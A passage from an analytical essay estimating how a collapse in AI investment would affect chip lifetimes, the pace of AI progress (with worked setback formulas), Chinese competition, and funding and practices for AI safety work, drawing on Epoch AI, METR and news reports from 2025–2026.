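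A bust could keep chips in use longer. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said in 2025 that the company had been short of space and power, not of chips. When power is scarce, an old chip uses electricity that a newer one could use to do more work, so owners have reason to replace it early. After a bust there would be spare power and fewer new chips, so owners would have less reason to replace old ones, though wear would still limit how long they lasted. Burry's estimate of two or three years is therefore more plausible if the boom continues than after a bust.

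Buildings and power connections should last much longer. Hood said Microsoft's sites would last 15 to 20 years and was very confident that the company would need them all. Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, hopes that power stations will be the boom's legacy, because cheap electricity is useful for almost anything. Ari Peskoe of Harvard Law School told the Bulletin that long-distance power lines would be useful in many circumstances, and that new power stations could serve other customers if there was demand. But if many data centres closed, much of the local equipment built for them would probably be unnecessary.

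Electricity customers may have to pay for that equipment. American utilities plan to invest $1.4 trillion between 2025 and 2030 and are raising rates for households and small businesses. Nearly 30 states have proposed or approved special rates for large users, and some regulators want exit fees from data centres that close early. Without these protections, a utility could ask regulators to let it recover the loss from all its customers, who, unlike Victorian railway shareholders, did not choose to take the risk.

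The Indian Express suggests using idle data centres for genome sequencing, drug discovery and climate models. Many of the chips could do that work, but laboratories would need money to rent them and may need only a small share of a data centre's capacity.

### Comparing precedents fairly

Anyone can find a precedent for a conclusion they already hold. Optimists usually pick the railways, and pessimists can pick the AI winters. One safeguard is to choose the features that matter before looking at how each case ended, then score every case, including the failures, on all of them. It also helps to fix a date for judging success, since the first railway mania looked like a mistake in 1841 but a triumph a few years later.

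The table scores each case from 0 (bad) to 2 (good) on four features. AI has two rows because its scores depend on the kind of bust. The scores are rough judgements.

| Case | Little debt | Assets last | Demand keeps growing | Technology keeps improving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British railways, 1840s | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Telecoms networks, 2000–02 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Dot-com companies, 2000–02 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
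| AI winters | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| AI now, if lenders withdraw | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| AI now, if the technology disappoints | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Adding up the scores would be a mistake because debt mostly affects how far the damage spreads, while the other features affect how much of value remains. AI gets a 1 for debt because both profits and borrowing have paid for the boom. It gets a 1 for durability because the sites last far longer than the chips.

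By these measures, the railways are a poor guide to an AI bust, since the AI boom relies more on debt and its most expensive assets wear out sooner. The AI winters are a reasonable guide only if AI stops improving or customers turn away from it. Even then the comparison is loose, because the AI of the 1970s had hardly any customers, while ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users by August 2025.

The table leaves out how far investors' hopes exceed what customers will pay. This omission explains why the railways score so well despite ruining so many shareholders. In the 1840s, railway investors hoped for four times the revenue they got. The consultancy Bain & Company estimated in 2025 that AI companies would need $2 trillion a year to pay for their build-out and would fall $800 billion short, according to the Bulletin. They would then need about 1.7 times what they earned, a much smaller gap than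 the railways had, though this is a forecast while the railway figure is an actual result.

If lenders withdraw while people go on using AI, the telecoms bust is the closest match, except that fibre lasts longer than chips. The surplus fibre took until about 2010 to fill, and it was still in good condition when the traffic arrived. If AI demand took as long to catch up after a crash in 2027, it would do so around 2036, when the chips bought in 2026 would be ten years old and most of them probably scrap. The buildings and power connections could still be useful, but somebody would have to buy new chips.

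## Estimating how much a bust would slow AI development

Developers have improved their AI models largely by using more compute every year. A bust would slow the growth in compute, which would probably slow AI development. The length of the delay depends on how much progress comes from extra compute and how much from better methods, which researchers can keep improving with the chips they already have.

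A bust can also lengthen AI timelines, people's estimates of when AI will reach a given level, without delaying AI itself. *If an AI financial bubble popped how much would that change*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, separates two cases. If investors stop paying for new models, AI arrives later because of the bust. If investors leave because the technology is harder than they had hoped, AI was going to arrive later than they expected anyway, and the bust is evidence of that, not the cause.

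### From money to capability

It takes a long time to turn money into compute. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* that a large order of chips takes about half a year, a very large data centre with its power plant takes two to three years, and a new chip factory takes four to five years.

This is why Todd thinks that past investment has already "baked in" much of the coming growth in compute. If companies cut their spending now, he argues, AI development might not slow for a couple of years, and by then further advances might have brought investors back. One reader, who had feared that low investment and slow progress would reinforce each other, found this a good reason to worry less.

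Todd's point is stronger for buildings than for chips. Microsoft now puts about 75 per cent of its capital expenditure into short-lived equipment, mostly chips, up from 50 per cent a year earlier, according to the Taiwanese news report *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手 CoreWeave、Nebius盤後重挫* (UDN). If a company cancels chip orders, its researchers could notice within months.

Researchers use compute to train new models and to run experiments, and experiments probably take the larger share. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) assume for one calculation that training takes a tenth of the total. Experiments lead to better algorithms, which get the same result from less computation. Multiplying growth in training compute by growth in algorithmic efficiency gives growth in effective compute, a rough measure of how fast AI is advancing.

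### A worked example

Suppose training compute grows 5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency 3-fold. Effective compute then grows 15-fold a year, or 225-fold in two years.

Now suppose a bust holds compute growth down to 1.5-fold a year for two years while algorithms improve as before. Effective compute grows 4.5-fold a year, or about 20-fold in two years, and ends up at about one-eleventh of what it would have been. Once growth returns to 15-fold a year, developers need about 11 months to make up the difference, so the bust has set them back by that long.

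The general formula is

setback = T × [1 − ln(c × a) / ln(C × A)]

where T is the length of the bust in years, C and A are the normal yearly growth factors for compute and algorithms, and c and a are the factors during the bust.

| Two-year bust | Compute growth per year | Algorithmic progress per year | Setback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only compute slows | 1.5-fold | 3-fold | 11 months |
| Algorithms slow somewhat | 1.5-fold | 2-fold | 14 months |
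| Algorithms slow in proportion to compute | 1.5-fold | 1.3-fold | 18 months |

A developer that spends the same amount on training every year still gets about 1.5-fold annual growth in computing power, because chips keep improving. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated on 5 November 2026, puts the improvement in performance per dollar at 49 per cent a year. The 1.5-fold growth in the example therefore represents a freeze in spending, not a cut. Most of the setback comes from the end of rapid growth, so a cut would add little to it. If spending on training fell by 30 per cent and stayed at that level for the two years, the setback would be about 12 months instead of 11.

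A collapse in investment, defined earlier as a 30 per cent fall in the big technology companies' capital expenditure, would have a similar effect on the world's supply of chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. If spending fell by 30 per cent after a year like that, and chips kept improving at the same rate, the stock would still grow about 1.7-fold in the first year and 1.6-fold in the second. This ignores chips that wear out, so 1.5-fold a year is a reasonable figure for a collapse.

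### How uncertain the inputs are

Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown 5-fold a year since 2020, with a 90 per cent interval of 4-fold to 6-fold. With the other inputs unchanged, that range moves the 11-month setback only to between 9 and 12 months. A bigger worry is that the leading companies have stopped publishing the figures, so the trend may have changed without outsiders noticing. The largest training run that Epoch lists is Grok 4, which xAI released in the middle of 2025.

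Algorithmic progress is much harder to measure. Whitfill and his co-authors estimate it at about 3.5-fold a year, close to the 3-fold in the example, but their 95 per cent interval runs from roughly 2-fold to 37-fold. If a bust doesn't slow algorithmic progress, the setback is between 12 and 13 months at the 2-fold rate and less than six months at the 37-fold rate. The setback is shorter at the higher rate because compute is then not the main source of progress.

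Effective compute is also an imperfect guide to what models can do. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests into a single score. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason. Training compute grew at about the same rate throughout. A new kind of model can therefore speed up progress without faster growth in compute, and no one can plan when the next one will arrive.

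### When algorithms need compute too

The 11-month estimate assumes that researchers find better algorithms just as fast when compute is scarce. Whitfill and colleagues assume nearly the opposite. In their model, progress in algorithms depends on experiments, and experiments depend on compute:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is algorithmic efficiency and E is the compute available for experiments. λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

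They measure capability by the time horizon, a metric from the research organisation METR. A model with a one-hour horizon succeeds half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person an hour. From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months, while OpenAI's research compute also grew at a fairly steady rate. Combining those trends with their model, the researchers conclude that the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to the growth rate of research compute, so if compute grows at half the rate, the horizon does too.

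To test part of this, they compared models of different sizes from two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose developers trained the small and large versions in much the same way. Within each family, the time horizon rose with training compute roughly as the rule implies. A single slope explained about 91 per cent of the variation, or 95 per cent after a correction for how efficiently the developers used their compute. But most of the horizons were estimates from other benchmarks, and the largest models did slightly worse than the line predicts.

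The researchers then applied the rule to OpenAI's own spending forecast, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Models would reach a one-month horizon at 50 per cent reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 per cent reliability, the delay would be seven years. Later milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them has to happen after growth slows. If larger models gain less from each increase in compute, the delay for a one-week horizon grows from two years to seven. These estimates do not assume a bust, since OpenAI forecast the slowdown while still expecting to spend vast sums.

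If growth in compute falls from 5-fold to 1.5-fold a year, the growth rate (in logarithms) drops to a quarter of its old value. Under the proportional rule, two years of bust then produce six months of progress at the old pace, a setback of 18 months. Hiring changes this only a little. The paper's estimates of how much human researchers contribute put the setback at about 16 months if OpenAI's staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year, and about 19 months if hiring stops.

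Eighteen months is probably too high an estimate of the setback from a two-year bust, though. The rule assumes that algorithmic progress adjusts to slower compute growth almost at once, which is a fair approximation when compute is growing 5-fold a year. At 1.5-fold the adjustment takes much longer, because researchers still have all the chips they had before the crash and ideas don't suddenly become harder to find. Solving the equation year by year, with λ between 0.5 and 1 and the paper's estimate of 0.95 for λ/β, gives a setback of 13 to 14 months, close to the middle row of the table.

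METR's own paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), predicts a milder effect, in which limits on compute slow the growth of time horizons "somewhat" and companies partly compensate by putting more money into algorithms. Companies could do that if they were short of chips or electricity, but a bust would leave them short of money, so they would have less to spend on algorithms too.

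### Compute growth may slow without a bust

Compute growth would probably have slowed even without a bust, whereas all these estimates of the setback assume it would have stayed at 5-fold a year. Epoch estimates that each tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds about a year to the time between planning a project and using it. On the old trend, a developer would have had a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2030, but longer lead times would delay that until about 2035.

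Developers have also been making training runs about 1.4 times longer each year. Epoch AI expects this to stop being worthwhile when runs reach about nine months, probably around 2027. Without further increases in run length, 5-fold annual growth would fall to about 3.6-fold. A bust that cut growth from 3.6-fold to 1.5-fold for two years would set progress back by about nine months instead of 11.

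A commenter on *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, an Alignment Forum post, expects an even larger slowdown without a bust. The commenter thinks the biggest training systems will use 2 gigawatts of power in 2028, when the trend would require 5, and will reach 5 only around 2030. If that is right, some of the slow progress in 2029 would happen even without a crash in 2027, and attributing all of it to the crash would overstate the crash's effect.

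### Cheap chips and new ideas

The most common objection to this calculation is that chips would survive a crash, leaving a glut of compute. A commenter on *We're not prepared for an AI market crash*, a post about how campaigners should respond to one, pointed out that developers can cut training and research at short notice, while the data centres that serve customers cost far more and need years of use to pay for themselves. Cloud companies would therefore take most of the losses, compute would become cheap, and AI companies might end up about as well off as before.

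The post's author agreed, and found it worrying. The remaining research teams could rent cheap chips for at least three years. Many would have concluded that making existing designs bigger was a dead end. Without investors pressing them to release products, they could try new designs, some of which might need far less compute.

Cheap chips would help developers less than it might seem. If rents halved, a developer with an unchanged budget could rent twice as much compute, which would recover about three months of the setback in the worked example. Rents for Nvidia's chips in China fell by nearly 60 per cent in the data-centre bust described earlier, and a fall that large would recover almost four months. But few developers would have an unchanged budget after a bust.

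Not every bust produces a glut of AI chips. Rents for the chips rose by around 30 per cent in the first months of 2026 because demand had outrun supply, and demand was still high at Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon in late October, as Chittum (2026) reported in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*. If lenders withdraw while customers still want more AI than companies can provide, chips will stay expensive. A glut will occur only if customers lose interest, and developers will then lose the revenue they would need to rent the spare chips.

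The argument about new designs is harder to quantify. In the worked example, a breakthrough design that used compute 11 times more efficiently would cancel the whole setback. But researchers also have strong reasons to look for such a design during a boom, when they have more colleagues and bigger budgets. A bust would help them find one only if commercial pressure has been keeping them away from the best ideas, and nobody has good evidence on whether it has.

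### Who could keep paying

By the autumn of 2026, most of the hyperscalers could no longer pay for their data centres out of profits, so they too needed investors. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) reports that Alphabet, Amazon and Meta all had negative free cash flow in the third quarter, meaning that more cash left each business than came in after capital expenditure. Finance.ua's *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ*, which relays figures from the Financial Times, puts their combined shortfall at about $45 billion, compared with a surplus of $36 billion a year earlier. Only Microsoft still had cash left over after capital expenditure.

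The four companies spent $207 billion in the quarter. Without borrowing, selling new shares or drawing on reserves, they would have had to cut that by $45 billion, or 22 per cent. They would still have spent over 40 per cent more than in the same quarter of 2025. So a closed bond market alone would not cause a 30 per cent collapse. It could if the companies' cloud revenue fell at the same time, and some of that revenue comes from AI developers who would also be in financial trouble.

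The companies will depend more on outside money if they keep to their plans. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* cites a Bank of America estimate that the hyperscalers could spend up to $1.16 trillion in 2027, about $163 billion more than their operations would bring in.

Independent developers need more help with financing. In August, Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examined nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's data centres and chips, and concluded that finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute. Lenders had committed $34.5 billion for chips designed by Google. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, promised to cover most losses on $30 billion of that debt if Anthropic stopped paying. Lenders charged 8.5 per cent interest on the unprotected debt and 5.75 per cent on most of the protected debt.

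Some of that money should keep flowing after a crash, because the lenders pay it out in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives. New deals could be harder to finance. On 25 November, the yield on CoreWeave's bonds reached almost 18 per cent, according to Reuters' *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout*. The cost of insuring Alphabet's debt also hit a record, and Google is one of the companies whose promises make lenders willing to fund Anthropic's data centres. The Information had already called capital, rather than compute, the main bottleneck when it introduced a panel with executives from three neoclouds.

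Developers can cut training in a bust, but they can't always leave data-centre owners with the loss. Anthropic leases Google's chips for five years and owes the rent whether or not it trains anything. It could stop a training run and use the chips to serve paying customers. That might save the company, but it would mean giving up the work that improves its models. The ability to cut training quickly is therefore a reason to expect both that developers would survive a bust and that progress would slow during it.

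### AI systems as researchers

AI systems already do some of the work of improving AI, and a company doesn't lose them when its shares fall, as it may lose human researchers. If AI systems could find better algorithms without more chips, a shortage of compute would matter much less. Whitfill and colleagues rule this out by assumption, as they acknowledge. In their main model, the supply of compute limits progress no matter how many human or AI researchers there are.

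Suppose AI researchers raise algorithmic progress from its normal 3-fold a year to 9-fold, which doubles its exponential growth rate, and keep it there during a bust. The setback from slower compute growth then shrinks from 11 months to less than eight. Some delay remains because developers still need compute to train the improved models.

Artificial researchers also need chips, but the same chips can run more of them each year. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an estimate that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold. A bust might therefore slow growth in the supply of artificial researchers less than growth in the supply of chips.

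How much AI models can do is unclear, though it is one of the most important inputs to estimating the slowdown. In November Epoch tried six models, including GPT-6.2 and Anthropic's Fable 5.2, on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. On 5 November METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. But the estimate is subjective and covers one company, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as Globaia explains, so outsiders cannot check it.

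### Catching up after a slowdown

In the worked example, developers return to their old speed after the bust but stay 11 months behind. To catch up, they would have to go faster than before. If compute grew 7-fold a year after the bust instead of 5-fold, catching up would take about seven years. At 10-fold a year, it would take three and a half.

Growth that fast looks very unlikely. Epoch calculates that once the leading developers use most of the world's AI chips, even 4-fold growth would require total capital spending to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Investors who had just lost money would have to agree to that spending.

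A partial recovery is more plausible. Builders could finish half-built sites that already have a power connection faster than they could build new ones. Researchers may also have ideas that worked in small experiments during the slump but that nobody could afford to try on a large model. Both would speed up progress in the first year or two after funding returned.

Recovery also depends on whether the teams stay together. Another commenter on the post about a market crash described a vicious circle in which models stop improving quickly, investors stop putting in money, developers cut costs, and models improve even more slowly. Others expected a richer company to buy any large developer that failed, along with its researchers. Both could happen in turn, but a sale within months of a failed funding round would preserve much more of the team than a sale after two years of layoffs.

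### China and open models

A bust that set American developers back by 11 months without slowing Chinese developers would reduce the American lead by 11 months. That is close to an upper limit for a bust of this size, because China has had its own crash in AI shares and its companies will also find it harder to raise money.

They also start with far less compute. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest known AI data centre. Epoch expects Huawei's chips to improve substantially by 2030. But it also expects American export controls to keep the company from scaling up as it would like, and a bust in the US wouldn't remove those controls.

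A bust might, however, make American export controls on chips easier to get around. The rules ban the sale of the most advanced chips to Chinese companies but don't stop those companies from using them remotely, as LaC News24 notes. Data-centre owners with empty halls would have good reason to look for customers abroad, so a glut could give Chinese developers more access to good chips than they have now.

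Followers need less compute than leaders in any case. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a LessWrong post, suggests that the compute needed to match an earlier model's abilities may fall 60-fold a year. The author acknowledges a weakness in the estimate, which leaves out many commercial models because outsiders don't know how much compute they used. But even a much slower fall would help developers of open models, which anyone can download and run, close in on a leader that had slowed down. Overtaking the leader is harder, because a follower that learns mainly by copying has less to learn from when the leader stops.

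A bust would probably narrow the gap between the leading American developers and everyone else. China would move ahead only if the bust lasted longer than two years or hit American developers much harder than Chinese ones.

### What companies have cut since October 2026

The largest companies had barely changed their spending plans when they last reported. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, added up the forecasts that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft gave in late October. Together they expected to spend $720 to $740 billion in 2026, compared with $720 to $745 billion in July. Microsoft lowered its figure by $5 billion because outside suppliers of computing capacity were late, and UDN reports that it expected some of the delayed capacity in the first half of 2027. Alphabet expected its spending to rise from just over $200 billion in 2026 to more than $300 billion in 2027. All these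 forecasts came before the steep fall of 5 November, and the companies' next results are due in early 2027.

Many of the data centre cancellations came before the sell-off, so falling share prices cannot explain them. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) puts the planned investment that stopped in the third quarter at $64 billion, and that quarter ended six days before the Nasdaq set its record. Caixin's *美国数据中心股持续遭抛售 下半年20余个项目被取消* (2026) counted more than 20 cancelled American projects in the second half of the year, as of 6 November.

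The clearest signs of a shortage of money are at OpenAI. It cut the target for its latest funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion and had secured $11 billion, according to The Paypers' *OpenAI reportedly lowers funding round target to USD 20 bln*. Its president had said it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, so $11 billion would cover less than three months. OpenAI was also discussing lowering its expectations for 2027 computing capacity, though Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026) links this to the elections and possible limits on construction. Its backers had become more careful before October. In August, Nvidia reduced a proposed guarantee for OpenAI's Ohio data centre from as much as $250 billion to less than $120 billion, according to Patrizio's *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center* (2026).

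Other reports are weaker. Freedom Bunker's *Musk Says “SoftBank Is Defaulting On Turbine Orders”* (2026) relays claims that Microsoft was winding down an agreement to rent AI capacity from Oracle and that the Dutch bank ING wanted to sell about $500 million of data-centre loans. Elon Musk gave no evidence for his claim that SoftBank, a major investor in OpenAI, had defaulted on orders for power-station turbines.

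Model releases have not slowed. OpenAI released GPT-6 in September, and by 17 November GPT-6.2 and Fable 5.2 were both available and topped Epoch's index. The muted response to GPT-6.2 is weak evidence of a general slowdown, and developers trained both models on chips they had obtained before the sell-off. More chips are on the way. Broadcom shipped twice as much computing power in Google's AI chips in the third quarter as in the second. If companies had cancelled chip orders in November, the missing chips would begin to matter around the middle of 2027. Since a large training run can last up to nine months, the first affected models might not appear until late 2027 or 2028.

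## How a bust would affect safety work and its funding

Many of the donors who fund AI safety, the research and policy work meant to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, own shares in AI companies. A fall in share prices makes these donors poorer the same day, although it may take a year or more to affect the models that developers release. Donors fund safety work at charities, universities and independent testing groups, while developers pay their own safety researchers out of revenue and investors' money.

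### Donors who own AI shares

Benjamin Todd argued in 2024 that a crash in AI shares could reduce funding for AI safety. One of the field's largest funders still seemed to hold shares in Meta, and other donors had stakes in Anthropic. He expected AI shares to crash at a time when other investments, including cryptocurrency, were falling too, so donors' capital might halve. They would then make fewer grants, some projects would close, and the people left would be discouraged. Selling AI shares beforehand would help only a little, because whatever the donors bought instead would probably fall as well.

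Todd's precedent was the crypto crash of 2022. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt that November. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a leading backer of effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations to where they do the most good and that supports a lot of AI safety work. FTX's charitable Future Fund, which started that February, had committed more than $100 million before the bankruptcy and gave nothing after it.

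Meta's shares also lost nearly two thirds of their value in 2022. That hurt Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, who set up the grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving with his wife, Cari Tuna. So two of the field's main sources of money shrank in the same year, though only one was connected to crypto.

It is harder to say how far grants fell overall. Todd expected an AI crash to tighten funding less than it tightened in 2023, but he gave no totals. Coefficient Giving has directed more than $8 billion since 2014, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, an Associated Press story published by KSL. That sum also includes grants for global health and animal welfare, and because it covers twelve years, it can't show a drop in any single year.

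FTX is an extreme case. Bankman-Fried received a 25-year prison sentence for fraud, and his fund's promises became worthless within days. If an honest company's shares halve, donors who hold them still have half their money, and the shares may recover, as Meta's had by the end of 2023. The events of 2022 support Todd's claim that grants fall when donors' shares do, but they are a poor guide to how far grants would fall in an AI bust.

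Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, told the Associated Press that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. Adding funders is sensible, but it gives little protection against a bust if the new ones all own shares in the same company.

### How much depends on Anthropic's share price

Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. KSL reports that he and Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit from it personally. But the nonprofit still loses money when the shares fall.

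Far more may come from Anthropic and its staff. Canelakes (2026) reports in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that the company has put 846.8 million shares, 5 per cent of the total, into a new Public Benefit Fund. TechCrunch estimates that employees have pledged another $23 billion in shares. The company matches gifts from long-serving employees three to one and gifts from newer employees one to one, which would add about $53 billion.

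The table shows how these sums change with the share price. The last two rows are calculations that assume nobody withdraws a pledge.

| Anthropic share price | Public Benefit Fund | Employees' gifts and company match | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $95 (early on the first day of trading) | $80 billion | $76 billion | $156 billion |
| $83 (offer price) | $70 billion | $66 billion | $136 billion |
| $41.50 (half the offer price) | $35 billion | $33 billion | $68 billion |
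| $8.30 (a tenth of the offer price) | $7 billion | $7 billion | $14 billion |

The table leaves out Anthropic's seven founders, who have said they will give away 80 per cent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price. Anthropic's prospectus calls these pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, so nobody can hold the founders to them after a crash.

Little of Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund is likely to pay for safety research outside the company. Anthropic says in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) that it keeps research relevant to AI safety in-house and might use the fund for large donations to traditional nonprofits or payments to particular groups of people. Its main example is help for workers whose jobs AI disrupts.

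The employees' gifts matter more here. UA.News' *Anthropic's IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* cites TechCrunch interviews suggesting that this money will probably go to effective altruist organisations and AI safety research, though nobody knows in what proportions. If AI safety got only 5 per cent, it would receive $3.8 billion at a share price of $95 and about $1.7 billion at half the offer price, either of which would be a lot for a small field.

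A crash in Anthropic's shares would therefore mainly shrink an expected windfall, because most of this money has not reached any charity yet. Many employees can't sell or give away the bulk of their shares until the spring of 2027, and the founders may have to wait until November. If the price collapsed over the winter, most donors would not have been able to sell first. Some of the money no longer depends on the share price, because Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, each sold more than $280 million of shares the day after trading began, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing*.

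Organisations that expand in expectation of the windfall run the greatest risk. Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell, a charity evaluator, to $1 billion in July because it expected much more money for such work. A safety group that hired twenty researchers on the same expectation would be much like a neocloud that had built a data centre before its customers had paid. The company match makes this worse because, on TechCrunch's estimates, charities lose about $3.30 for each dollar that an employee decides not to give.

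Some of Todd's readers thought donors should not own AI shares even in a boom. A donor with a large stake gets richer if nobody slows AI down, and that could influence which groups the donor supports. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reports a similar distrust of the outside groups that test AI models, partly because they share funders with the industry. That distrust would get worse if Anthropic's employees became the main donors to groups that check Anthropic's work. A crash would make those groups less dependent on Anthropic's success, but it would also leave them with less money for their work.

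### Whether slower AI needs less safety money

Todd himself argued that if a crash also slows AI, safety researchers will have longer to do their work and can manage with less money each year.

Suppose donors give $100 million a year to safety work and dangerous AI is four years away, so they will spend $400 million before it arrives. Then suppose a bust halves their grants for two years and delays dangerous AI by 11 months, the setback calculated earlier for a two-year bust in which only compute growth slows. Donors would spend $100 million during the bust and about $290 million in the 35 months after it. The total, about $390 million, is nearly as much as they would have spent without the bust.

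In this model, the funding cut that cancels the benefit of the delay equals the length of the delay divided by the length of the bust. For a two-year bust, that is 46 per cent if the delay is 11 months and 58 per cent if it is 14 months. The halving of grants that Todd feared falls within that range.

The model includes only money. It probably undervalues a delay, because some research has to wait for earlier results, however many people donors can pay. But it understates the harm from a funding cut, because a team that has broken up can't just start again when the grants return.

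The argument fails if shares fall but AI doesn't slow, which was roughly the situation in early December 2026. In that case, if grants halved for two years, donors in the example would spend $300 million instead of $400 million and gain no extra time.

It also fails if dangerous AI is close, because a model planned for 2027 would arrive roughly on schedule, after a year in which safety groups had been short of money. And it fails if donors stay away after investors return. Todd wrote that a 50 per cent fall in AI shares might add a couple of years to his estimate of when AI would transform society, but would hardly change his view of how much to spend on safety. Other donors may disagree.

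### Smaller safety teams or fewer risky training runs

A developer that runs short of money might shrink its safety team, test its models less and release them sooner. It might also cancel the most ambitious training runs, which would leave it with fewer dangerous models to test.

Amodei has unintentionally made a good case for the gloomier prediction. In a television interview on 19 November, he compared recent progress in AI to a machine that lets somebody who used to drive at 60 miles per hour go at 200. He said Anthropic would drive at 90 and use the rest of the "surplus" to build its models in the right way (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*). In this analogy, caution depends on having speed to spare, so if a bust cut the top speed to 90, Anthropic could keep its pace only by giving up the caution.

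Sarah Kreps of Cornell University expects the real test of Anthropic's promises to come when public benefit becomes costly, according to La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do, but will slow down only if the whole industry does. Hosting a few evaluators costs very little compared with a training run, so that promise would probably survive a bust. A promise to delay a profitable model would be less likely to survive.

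The L.A. Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) reports that Anthropic's public shareholders have no say in how the company is run. The founders control it through a special class of share, and together with the employees they can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is supposed to keep the company to its mission. But employees own shares too, and a crash would hit their savings. The people best placed to resist pressure from Wall Street would then have their own reasons to want the share price to recover quickly.

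OpenAI may be more exposed, because it still has to sell its shares. It has indicated that it may go public in 2027, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026). In October 2025, OpenAI agreed terms for its corporate structure with state attorneys general. An expert quoted by Fortune (2026) in June would not be surprised to see the company ask to change that agreement if its structure made it hard to list at a reasonable price. This is speculation about one company, but it describes how a weak market could loosen safety rules even if no safety researchers were dismissed.

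By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had $131 billion on hand when it filed its prospectus, far more than it had committed to spend on compute and infrastructure over the next year. It could pay its safety researchers through a long slump if it wanted to. OpenAI, by contrast, was still trying to fill a funding round that it had already cut by a third.

The case for the hopeful prediction starts with the pressure the boom puts on AI companies. Mills reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have to keep offering better models to justify valuations in the trillions. Lower expectations would relieve some of that pressure. Anthropic also admits in its prospectus that new models could develop too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. If a bust doubled the time between models, the same team would have twice as long to test each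 one.

A bust could also slow several AI companies at once by leaving them short of money. No developer will slow down alone, and Anthropic refuses to because its rivals would overtake it. The effect would be uneven, since Google can spend profits from its search business, and a weaker rival might take more risks to keep up. For example, it might be tempted to let AI systems do more of the research in place of expensive staff. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic already treats this as the core of its business plan.

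I think both predictions are partly right, at different times. A company can cut a team or bring forward a release within weeks, but cancelled chip orders take much longer to affect the models it trains. So the first year of a bust is likely to be bad for safety inside the companies, and any benefit from fewer training runs would come later.

The evidence since October isn't enough to settle this. The prospectus and the executives' statements describe intentions, and OpenAI's reported cutbacks concern its fundraising and computing capacity, not its safety staff. A team can also shrink for months through unfilled vacancies before anyone announces a layoff. Better evidence would be the number of safety researchers at each developer, the share of compute they get, and the time between the end of a model's training and its release.

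### Fewer developers with more power

Stuart Armstrong, who works on AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), wrote an essay called *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble*. LLMs, or large language models, are the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. One reader replied that even if the bubble burst, companies such as Google might survive in reasonable shape and be able to choose from the failed developers' researchers and nearly finished data centres.

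Mergers like that would make some safety work easier. Outside evaluators could spend more time on each developer, and the developers would find it easier to agree on limits. Five companies that all have to trust one another have ten relationships that can break down, while three companies have only three.

But each survivor would have more computing power, more researchers and more influence over governments. Customers would have fewer alternatives if they distrusted one company's models, and a flaw in one model would affect more of them. Two strong survivors might also race each other harder than five weak ones did.

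The effect on safety work would depend much on who bought the struggling developers. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which means its directors may weigh the public good against shareholders' profits. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Associated Press that Twitter's directors could not have turned down Elon Musk's very high offer in 2022 merely because they thought he would run the site badly, but that the directors of a public benefit corporation have more freedom to refuse. A developer that can't pay its bills has much less freedom, whatever its charter allows, and a buyer with an ordinary charter would not have to keep the old safety commitments.

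All of this is speculative. The reader who imagined Google buying what was left of failed AI companies offered no evidence about what happens to safety teams after a takeover.

### Where researchers would go

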